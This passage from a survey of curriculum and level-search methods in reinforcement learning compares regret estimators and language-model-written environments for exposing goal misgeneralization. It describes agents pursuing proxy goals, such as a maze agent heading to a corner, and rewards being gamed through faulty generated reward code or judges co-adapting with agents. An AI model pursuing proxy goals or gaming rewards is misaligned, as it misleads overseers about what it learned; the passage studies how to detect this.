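| All random levels that SFL sampled | 0.01 | 69% |
| Levels that SFL selected | 0.22 | 59% |

By this measure, the PLR and ACCEL buffers were hardly better than an unselected sample. Even the 50 highest-scoring levels in each buffer had very low learnability. The agent could solve most of the levels in these ACCEL buffers, so the buffers can't be read as a list of its failures.

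To test robustness, the researchers generated 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each finished agent ten times in every level, and selected the levels where it did worst. They then ran the agent again in those levels, because some of the poor results were only bad luck. In JaxNav, SFL's agents did better on their worst levels than agents from the other methods, although average success over all 10,000 levels was similar. SFL's agents also did better on their worst levels in Minigrid, the usual maze environment, where most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes. This test is closer to minimax regret than average success is, but it can't detect failures in kinds of levels that the generator almost never produces.

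One comparison suggests that the problem was the estimate of regret, not regret itself. When SFL used the score 1 − *p* and was given only solvable levels, so that the score was close to true regret, it matched ordinary SFL in JaxNav. It did badly when unsolvable levels were included, because an agent always fails them and they therefore get the highest score. Replacing MaxMC with learnability inside PLR and ACCEL improved both methods, which also suggests that the estimate was the weak part.

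SFL needs tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness in the environment. For other tasks, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the agent's returns in a level, but they did not test this.

### TRACED: adding surprise about the environment

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, keep positive value loss and add a second term. They train a separate network to predict what the agent will observe next, given its current observation and action. The average error of these predictions over an episode is the transition loss:

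estimated regret = positive value loss + α × transition loss

The weight α was 1 in mazes and 1.5 in the two-legged walking task. The idea is that an agent's regret depends partly on how badly it misjudges where its actions lead, and positive value loss doesn't measure that misjudgment.

TRACED also favours levels that help with other levels. After the agent trains on level *i*, the program checks how far the estimated regret of the levels replayed next has fallen:

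co-learnability of *i* = average over replayed levels *j* of (old estimate for *j* − new estimate for *j*)

TRACED ranks levels by estimated regret plus a multiple of co-learnability, and otherwise follows ACCEL. After 10,000 updates, TRACED's agents succeeded in 66% of attempts on 12 test mazes, compared with 54% for ACCEL's. ACCEL's agents reached 60% after 20,000 updates. In the walking task, TRACED's agents had an average return of 90, compared with 50 for ACCEL's after the same number of updates.

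The transition loss accounted for most of the gain. In a separate comparison on the mazes, the full method solved 70%. It solved 65% without co-learnability but only 40% without the transition loss, below ACCEL's 49%.

Cho and colleagues did not compare their estimate with true regret. They prove that the error from misjudging the environment is at most a multiple of the transition loss. This upper limit does not give the error's actual size or direction, so adding the loss can move the estimate further from true regret. A level may be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to reward.

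### Maximised Negative Advantage: counting disappointments

Positive value loss counts only the moments when an episode goes better than the agent predicted. Mead and colleagues argue that an episode on a hard level is more likely to go worse than predicted, and their estimator, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), scores these shortfalls.

For each step *t* of an episode, the program looks ahead *n* steps. At every step *k* of that stretch, it adds the rewards received so far to the return the agent then predicts, which gives the agent's outlook at that point:

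outlook(*k*) = *r*_t + γ*r*_{t+1} + … + γ^(*k*−1) *r*_{t+*k*−1} + γ^*k* *V*(*s*_{t+*k*})

*G*_t(*n*) = max over *k* from 0 to *n* of outlook(*k*) − outlook(*n*)

So *G*_t(*n*) is the best outlook along the way minus the outlook at the end. The program averages this over different values of *n*, giving each the weight (1 − λ)λ^*n*, and then over all *T* steps:

MNA = *C* × (1/*T*) Σ_t (average of *G*_t(*n*) over *n*)

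The factor *C* is 0 if the agent has never solved the level and 1 otherwise.

Suppose an agent predicts a return of 0.4 at the start of a maze and 0.8 when it reaches a junction. It then turns the wrong way and runs out of time. Its highest prediction was 0.8 and its actual return was 0, so *G* over the whole episode is 0.8. With γ and λ equal to 1, positive value loss is 0, because the agent always got less than it had predicted.

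The formula is based on the idea that an agent that reached a promising position could have done well from there. If the predictions are exact and nothing in the environment is random, the best possible return in this maze is at least 0.8, so the agent's regret is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. But real predictions can be too high, and a maze with no route to the goal may look promising until time runs out, which is why Mead and colleagues included *C*.

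They tested the estimator in ordinary mazes and in the key-and-door mazes described in the section on PAIRED, where the agent rarely needs the key during training. The table shows average solve rates over eight runs on 13 by 13 mazes. The test mazes in the last column all require the key.

| Method and score | Ordinary mazes | Mazes that require the key |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% |
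| SFL, learnability | 88% | 68% |
| PLR, positive value loss | 75% | 3% |
| PLR, MaxMC | 83% | 29% |
| PLR, MNA | 92% | 84% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% |

In the key mazes, PLR with either of the older estimators did much worse than random sampling, so the search was steering training away from the levels that mattered. Changing only the score raised PLR's solve rate to 84%, from 3% with one older estimator and 29% with the other.

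Mead and colleagues also used MNA to train a level builder that fills in each part of a maze only when the agent first sees it. Because the builder gets feedback throughout the episode, it is easier to train than PAIRED's. Agents trained with it solved 93% of the key mazes. When the training mazes grew to 21 by 21, they solved 80%, while agents trained using PLR and ACCEL with MNA fell to 43% and 31%. Training with the builder took about four times as long.

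MNA was not the best score everywhere. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, ACCEL did considerably better with MaxMC than with MNA. With MaxMC, it solved about half of the test puzzles, while SFL solved about 2%. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, and many of the rest are hard. The researchers suggest that a score designed to pick out the hardest levels is less useful when hard levels are already common.

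### Adaptive search or just easier levels?

A method can also produce better agents for reasons unrelated to its score. ACCEL's gains in the two-legged walking task came partly from starting on almost flat ground. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, from October 2026, tests this explanation on five simulated four-legged robots. It compares 14 ways of choosing training terrain, with five training runs of each method on each robot.

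Eight numbers describe the terrain, including its slope, the height of its stairs and the width of its gaps. A difficulty setting *d* scales all these features, from flat ground at *d* = 0 to the full terrain at *d* = 1. Ordinary domain randomization trains at *d* = 1. Two control methods also choose terrain at random but make it easier. The "easy" control always uses *d* = 0.1, and the "mixed" control picks *d* at random for each level. Neither control adapts to the robot's performance, so any advantage over ordinary domain randomization comes only from easier terrain.

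The comparison also includes a curriculum, common in legged robotics, that estimates neither regret nor learnability. It raises a level's difficulty when at least half of the robots on that level succeed and lowers the difficulty when they cover too little ground.

A robot succeeds if it travels a set distance without falling. The first number in each cell is the success rate on random terrain at *d* = 0.25. The second is the success rate on structured terrain unlike any used in training, such as regular stairs and trenches. The last column counts how many times, in 20 comparisons (four for each robot), a method was either the best or not significantly worse than the best.

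| Training method | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot | Among the best, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 85 / 53 | 35 / 30 | 20 / 20 | 21 / 22 | 15 / 10 | 0 |
| Easy control | 90 / 55 | 62 / 39 | 33 / 24 | 60 / 28 | 14 / 8 | 4 |
| Mixed control | 90 / 59 | 61 / 43 | 26 / 27 | 36 / 34 | 16 / 12 | 7 |
| Robotics curriculum | 88 / 59 | 62 / 46 | 34 / 28 | 60 / 43 | 17 / 12 | 13 |
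| Robust PLR | 87 / 55 | 46 / 38 | 24 / 24 | 34 / 37 | 14 / 10 | 0 |
| Robust PLR with learnability | 86 / 56 | 45 / 41 | 22 / 25 | 31 / 45 | 17 / 15 | 5 |
| ACCEL | 91 / 58 | 54 / 45 | 28 / 33 | 55 / 38 | 17 / 17 | 11 |
| PAIRED | 82 / 50 | 29 / 37 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 27 | 18 / 15 | 1 |

On random terrain, easier levels explain much of the improvement. On the Go1 robot, the easy control raised success from 35% to 62%, matching the robotics curriculum and exceeding ACCEL. On unfamiliar terrain, it fell behind both and was never among the best methods. Adapting to the robot therefore seems to help with new kinds of terrain, although the mixed control came close on some robots without adapting. The study concludes that no method was best everywhere. On three of the five robots, the best method on random terrain was not the best on unfamiliar terrain.

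Changing only the score had mixed effects. In a version of ACCEL that also makes edited terrain harder, replacing positive value loss with learnability lowered success on random terrain from 91% to 84% on W01-TEK but raised it from 49% to 57% on Go1.

These rankings depend on the amount of training, since the Go1 and Barkour robots were still improving when training ended. The full terrain was also very hard for most of the robots, with the best method solving 19% of it on Go1 and at most 5% on Go2, Barkour and Spot. Ordinary domain randomization therefore spent much of its training on levels that were too difficult.

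If training on random easy terrain can improve a robot as much as an adaptive search does, better test results do not show that the search found informative failures. A researcher using such a search to find faults would have to examine the levels it selected.

### The scores for an agent that goes to the corner

The corner-goer from the background section shows how these scores might handle a proxy goal. Suppose it is in a maze where the cheese is reachable but not in the corner. Reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, and γ and λ are both 1. The agent's predictions are also based on its proxy goal, so it expects a return of 1 throughout.

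The table compares three agents. One corner-goer never reaches the cheese in this maze, while another runs into it by accident in 5% of attempts. The third agent is a half-skilled navigator that tries to reach the cheese, succeeds half the time and correctly predicts a return of 0.5. In the PAIRED row, the antagonist has the same fault as the protagonist and gets four attempts. For the agents that sometimes succeed, the scores are averages over many attempts, after at least one success. All the figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments.

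| Score | Corner-goer, never succeeds | Corner-goer, succeeds in 5% of attempts | Half-skilled navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Best return so far − average return | 0 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| MaxMC | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| MNA | 0 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| PAIRED's difference | 0 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The first corner-goer has the highest possible regret, yet every practical score in the table is zero or negative for it. All of these scores are positive for the half-skilled navigator, whose learnability score is the highest possible.

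These zeros result from never succeeding, whatever the cause. An agent that has never learned to use a key also gets zero learnability in a maze where it needs one. But an agent that is gradually learning a skill usually goes through a stage of succeeding sometimes, and its weakness can show up in the scores then. Becoming more competent does not help expose the corner-goer's weakness, because the more directly it heads for the corner, the less often it runs into the cheese by accident.

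MNA comes closest to detecting the first corner-goer. The agent expects 1 and gets 0, so the score would be 1 without the factor *C*. But the agent would also expect 1 and get 0 if walls sealed off the cheese, and its true regret there would be 0. The program sets *C* to 0 for every level the agent has never solved, so it discards both mazes.

TRACED might still give the maze a positive score, because its second term does not depend on success. A network that has almost always seen cheese in the corner may predict observations poorly when the cheese is elsewhere. Poor predictions would mark the maze as unfamiliar, but they would also mark a maze with an unusual arrangement of walls that way.

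### What could reveal the corner-goer

An accidental success changes most of these scores. With SFL's setting of 2,000 steps per level, a mouse whose episodes last 128 steps gets about 15 attempts at each maze. If it reaches the cheese in 5% of attempts, it has about a 54% chance of doing so at least once. The maze's learnability would be only about 0.05, the same as for a maze that the mouse solves 95% of the time. But SFL ranks levels against one another, and if the mouse always reaches the corner, every maze with cheese there has a learnability of 0. The maze that scores 0.05 could therefore still reach the top of the list.

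Accidents are also more likely in some mazes than in others. If the cheese is one square away from the route to the corner, a single random step may reach it. The agent could learn to make small detours in such mazes and then longer ones, as long as the generator or the edits can put cheese that close to the route.

Exploration early in training also helps. Before the mouse settles on the corner, it moves more randomly and may reach cheese in many places. A method that stores the best return for each level keeps a record of that success, but SFL doesn't, because it regularly discards its list and measures success rates again.

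Abdel Sadek and colleagues could often correct the corner-goer using an estimate based on the best return so far, probably because of accidents and exploration. So the reasoning above does not show that such estimates always fail.

In PAIRED, the antagonist's reward depends on reaching the cheese, even if it has learned to go to the corner. If the antagonist finds the cheese by accident and the protagonist does not, the antagonist and the adversary both earn a reward, which trains them to repeat what they did. A separate antagonist that had already trained with cheese in random places would immediately earn 1 more than the protagonist. But a designer who thought to train it that way would already suspect that the position of the cheese mattered.

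A more general remedy is to check whether each level is solvable. Rutherford and colleagues' score of 1 − *p*, restricted to solvable levels, gives the first corner-goer a 1. So does MNA if a solvability check replaces *C*. Checking whether a level is solvable is often much easier than finding its best possible return. In a maze, the program only has to find a route to the cheese, and some generators can guarantee that every level has a solution. But Mead and colleagues note that the check is often impractical in complex environments. Even where it is possible, 1 − *p* would also be high in levels with irreducible regret, where the agent cannot see what it needs to know.

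## Language models that write the test environments

Every search described so far can change only the features that a person has made changeable. ACCEL, for example, cannot move the cheese unless the designer includes that edit. A search that writes levels as code can add a locked door, or park a car so that it narrows the lane, even if nobody has listed doors or parked cars as free parameters. Large language models can write such code, and they can also explain what they are changing and why.

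Using a language model does not by itself widen the search. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on puzzles in which several agents have to cross a grid of holes without colliding. After each round of training, the model received counts of its own errors and chose the settings for the next round's puzzles. This automates work that Chen and colleagues describe as largely manual, in which people read logs, guess at a model's weaknesses and redesign the environment. But the model could adjust only three settings for each map size: its share of the puzzles, the density of holes and how often an agent has to wait. On test puzzles with three agents, the model trained this way produced valid plans 52% of the time, compared with 40% after training with random settings.

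### COvolve: levels and policies as programs

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, use a language model, GPT-5.2, to write both the levels and the agents. Each agent's policy is a Python program instead of a neural network. The method repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes several altered versions of the current policy. The program keeps the one that succeeds most often in the newest level.
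2. Every stored policy plays every stored level for 100 episodes.
3. The program calculates which mixture of the stored policies has the best worst-case success rate.
4. The language model writes several altered versions of the newest level. The program keeps the one in which the mixture succeeds least often.

If *m*_ij is the success rate of policy *i* in level *j*, step 3 chooses the probabilities *p*_i that achieve

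max over *p* of min over *j* of Σ_i *p*_i *m*_ij

Suppose policy A always succeeds in level 1 and never in level 2, while policy B succeeds half the time in level 1 and always in level 2. A's worst-case success rate is 0 and B's is 1/2. An agent that picks A for a third of its episodes and B for the rest succeeds 2/3 of the time in both levels.

The game is zero-sum because the level writer loses whatever success rate the policies gain. This is Wald's maximin rule, not minimax regret, so the level writer would do best by making every level impossible. COvolve prevents this with safeguards that the language model may not alter. In mazes, the level's code has to call a routine that checks for a route to the goal, accounting for locked doors and keys. In a two-dimensional navigation task, where a disc has to reach a rectangle, a similar routine checks that the disc fits through the gaps. The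 third task is driving in CARLA, a realistic traffic simulator, where the safeguards include a ban on buses and trucks that could block the road.

The levels became much harder over time, as the mazes went from empty rooms to chains of locked doors and the roads filled with cars that braked suddenly or stuck out into the lane. The newest policy often did badly on older levels, while the mixture maintained its success rate across the whole collection. The mixture had less of an advantage over the newest policy on test levels from outside the collection. Both solved three standard mazes every time. In an unfamiliar town, the mixture's average score was 0.71 and the newest policy's was 0.62, but with only two runs this difference could be due to chance.

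COvolve searches only for harder levels. Its prompts require the level writer to keep the task the same, and they give the policy writer a written description of the goal. This avoids the ambiguity in CoinRun, where the agent had to infer its goal from rewards that fitted both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. A person can also see a policy's goal by reading its code. The best maze policy, for example, is a route planner that looks up the goal tile in the grid.

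COvolve's method of selecting levels would still suit a search for wrong goals. Most practical regret estimators fail to flag a maze where a mouse that heads for the corner never reaches the cheese. COvolve's rule would rank that maze first, because the mouse's success rate there is 0 and the safeguards have already confirmed that the maze is solvable. Sygkounas and colleagues did not apply the search to agents that had learned from rewards.

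### Dreaming in Code: levels within reach

In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) use a language model only to write training levels for an ordinary neural-network agent. Their method, DiCode, trains agents to play Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters on successively deeper floors of a large generated world. Each level is a program that sets the starting situation, some of the rules and a goal. The process starts with four hand-written levels, one of which gives the agent a wooden sword, puts a zombie a few squares away and makes health recover five times as fast as usual.

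DiCode chooses which levels to build on by their learnability, which is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time. A level can become a parent only if the agent solves it in at least half of its attempts and solves each level already derived from it in less than a quarter. Among these candidates, a level with a success rate of 50% is about 2.8 times as likely to be chosen as one with a rate of 90%. The language model receives a description of the parent and the agent's current success rates, describes a new level in words, and then writes the code. A short trial run filters out programs that crash. In one case, the agent had become good at making iron armour when materials and workstations were close by, so the model wrote a version without them.

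After 2 billion steps, DiCode's agents had an average return of 48.55, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative. They defeated gnome warriors, which live on a deep floor, in 15% of episodes and gnome archers in 11%, while the other methods' agents defeated neither. But the UED methods in this comparison could choose only the random seeds that determine the terrain, not the rules or the agent's starting equipment. When Mitsides and colleagues let the language model choose only each level's goal, the return fell to 42.82, so most of the gain depended on the wider level space. The return also fell, to 41.12, when the model received no information about the parent level or the agent's performance.

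A person who knows the game well can supply much of what the language model contributes. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule-based program to generate Craftax training tasks from the game's recipes, floors and order of achievements. Agents trained on these tasks scored 46.70 without any language model. DiCode scored 45.88 with an 80-billion-parameter language model and 48.55 with a 235-billion-parameter one. The case for using a language model is therefore strongest in environments that nobody has yet analysed in this detail.

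DiCode also ran into a version of the question of skill versus goal. Craftax gives frequent small rewards for simple things such as eating, and an agent could collect these and ignore the goal of the level it was in. The language model then received a low success rate, which could mean either that the level was too hard or that the agent was not attempting it. Mitsides and colleagues solved this by adding a bonus for completing the level's goal:

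bonus = max(*d*, 2 × the agent's latest average return in the full game)

Here *d* is a fixed minimum. An agent that averages 30 in the full game receives at least 60 for completing the goal, so ignoring the goal no longer earns more. The agents had been collecting rewards that the game really offered, so they had not misgeneralized. The bonus makes a low success rate better evidence of missing skill, but only by changing what the agent learns. A new reward has no effect on an agent that has stopped learning, so someone testing such an agent would need another way to tell the two explanations apart.

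Like COvolve, DiCode searches for difficult levels. Its selection rule is poorly suited to finding wrong goals because a level that the agent always fails cannot become a parent. In a variant of DiCode with a smaller language model, Zhu and colleagues found that 58% of the levels where the agent did well on its first training attempt later qualified as parents, compared with 7.5% of those where it failed. A maze that exposes the corner-goer would probably be in the second group and have no descendants.

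### Changing the task along with the level

DiCode gives each level its own goal, but always as a step towards playing one game well. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) go further by letting the search vary the task itself. Their method, ATLAS, uses no language model. It describes each task as a reward machine, a small diagram of stages with a rule for moving from one to the next. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the agent starts in stage 0, moves to stage 1 when it faces a ball, and moves to stage 2 when it then faces a red square. Reaching this last stage gives it a reward of 1. The agent's network receives both the diagram and the agent's view of the room.

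Many random pairs of task and level make no sense, such as a task about a red door in a level with no doors. When the program drew tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Domain randomization therefore trained its agents almost entirely on unsolvable pairs, and they solved almost none of the test problems. Versions of Robust PLR and ACCEL that score each pair by estimated regret did far better, because unsolvable pairs soon dropped out of their buffers. ACCEL could edit the task as well as the level, and removing either kind of edit made its agents significantly worse.

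The advantage disappeared when the program built each task from objects present in the level. This raised the share of solvable pairs to 83.4%. Domain randomization then matched the regret-based methods, with a success rate of about 92% on hand-designed problems. The regret-based search had helped mainly because the earlier generator produced mostly impossible problems.

The mouse has the same intended goal in every maze, but an ATLAS agent is meant to carry out whatever task it receives. Varying the task makes it harder for an agent to do well by pursuing a fixed proxy goal. An agent that always heads for balls does well at "go to a ball" but fails in the same room when the task is "go to a key".

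Such an agent could still consistently misinterpret its tasks. For example, if most training rooms contained only one square, an agent could ignore the word "red" and rarely lose reward. The fault would appear only when a task about a red square was paired with a room that also contained a blue one, so a tester would need to find distinguishing pairs of tasks and levels, rather than distinguishing levels alone. ATLAS might find these pairs, because the agent would have high regret on them, but Furelos-Blanco and colleagues measured only how many problems the agents solved. A tester could learn more by running recordings of failed attempts through the reward machines for other tasks. If an agent that should have gone to the red square repeatedly completed "go to a square" instead, that would suggest a wrong goal more than a missing skill.

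### Asking GPT-4 what might go wrong

An earlier study, *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (Nait El Barj and Sautory, 2024), used a language model to look directly for a wrong goal. The researchers repeated the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, with the cheese in a region around the top right corner, and trained agents with ten different region sizes. They paused training after 50 million steps and gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 recordings of the agent's behaviour, with each maze written as a grid of numbers. They told the model that the mouse was supposed to reach the cheese and that training was going well, then asked in which settings the mouse might fail.

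In 80% of queries, GPT-4's answer included the problem that the cheese and its location could not be told apart in training. This is the only study here in which a language model identified a feature that an agent might have mistaken for its goal. One answer listed eight possible problems, including moving walls, larger mazes, new starting points and fake cheese. Most would apply to any maze agent, so it is unclear how much GPT-4 relied on the recordings. The researchers, who already knew the answer from the earlier experiment, followed up only the suggestion about the cheese's location.

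The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in the maze and recorded 158 attempts by the same agent. They asked GPT-4 to choose the better attempt in each of 1,800 pairs. It chose the attempt shown second 56% of the time and the one shown first 43%, so they asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers. A separate network learned from these choices to predict which behaviour GPT-4 would prefer. For the last 25 million steps, the agent trained on this network's output instead of the original reward.

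With cheese in random places, the agent trained this way did better than an ordinary agent for seven of the ten region sizes and about as well for the other three. The largest gain was at size 4. There was no gain at size 1, although GPT-4 had identified the problem. The new mazes were used only to train the reward network. The agent itself went back to training on its original mazes, where going to the corner and going to the cheese were the same thing, so the new reward could not teach it the difference.

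GPT-4 was also an unreliable judge. It was right 77% of the time when asked whether a given path reached the cheese, where guessing would have scored 50%. It could solve only 10% of the mazes itself, and those all needed three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory take this as a hopeful sign that a model can supervise a task it cannot do, though a few lines of ordinary code would have answered this question correctly every time. Language models have improved a lot since early 2024, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. A better judge would still not have prevented the failure at size 1, because it came from the training mazes.

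### Who decides what counts as success

As a language model writes more of an environment, people check less of it. The theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumes that distinguishing levels have a reliable reward for the intended goal. In mazes, a designer can meet that assumption by writing "1 for reaching the cheese" once. If every environment has a new task, each one also needs a new reward.

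Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, have a language model write complete environments, including the code that calculates the reward. The same model then attempts to solve them. It also writes a hint for each environment, and the method estimates regret from the effect of that hint:

estimated regret = average return with the hint − average return without it

The hint replaces PAIRED's antagonist. If the model's average return is 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, the estimated regret is 0.35. This estimate accounts for 40% of the environment writer's reward. The other 60% depends on whether the model's success rate is near or within a target range of 40% to 60%, so the search is mainly for environments of suitable difficulty. After training on the generated environments, a model with 30 billion parameters averaged 58.3 on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning,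 compared with 53.0 after training on the best fixed set.

An environment with an error in its reward code could, however, look excellent for training. Suppose a puzzle asks for the second-largest number, but the code rewards the largest. The environment writer can see the code when it writes the hint, so the hint may point towards the answer that the code accepts. If the model then succeeds with the hint and fails without it, the estimated regret is high, and training teaches the model to answer the wrong question. For games, the method checks that the code runs, which would not catch this error. The good results on outside tests suggest that such errors did not dominate training, but they do not show how common the errors were.

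*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes the wider risk of relying on a model to judge success. The model's judgement is a proxy for what people want. If the agent, the environment writer and the judge all adapt to one another, their scores can keep rising while performance by any independent measure stalls or falls. An independent measure is especially important when looking for wrong goals, because a judge that shares the agent's misconception would approve of its behaviour.

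| Study | What the method varies | What determines success | What the search looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sygkounas and colleagues | Code for levels and policies | A fixed check for each task | Low success in solvable levels |
| Mitsides and colleagues | Starting situation, rules and goal | Combinations of the game's own achievements | Levels the agent sometimes solves |
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | Tasks and levels | A reward machine | High estimated regret |
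| Chen and colleagues | Three settings for each map size | Fixed rules | Common types of error |
| Liu and colleagues | Entire environments | Code from the language model | Medium difficulty and a large effect of hints |
| Nait El Barj and Sautory | The cheese's location, after GPT-4's suggestion | GPT-4's preferences | A wrong goal |

Only the last of these studies set out to find cases where an agent had mistaken another goal for the intended one. The others looked for levels of useful difficulty or for missing skills, even where their methods could also have found mistaken goals. *TRACE* (2026) also looks for missing skills. It gives a language model a written description of a skill that another model lacks and asks for an environment to train that skill.

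Generated hypotheses carry less risk than generated rewards. If a language model suggests that a mouse is going to the corner, a tester can check this in one easy maze, so a wrong suggestion wastes only one experiment. A wrong reward affects every agent that trains on it. When a person can write a reliable test of success, it makes sense to let the language model propose levels and hypotheses but not rewards.
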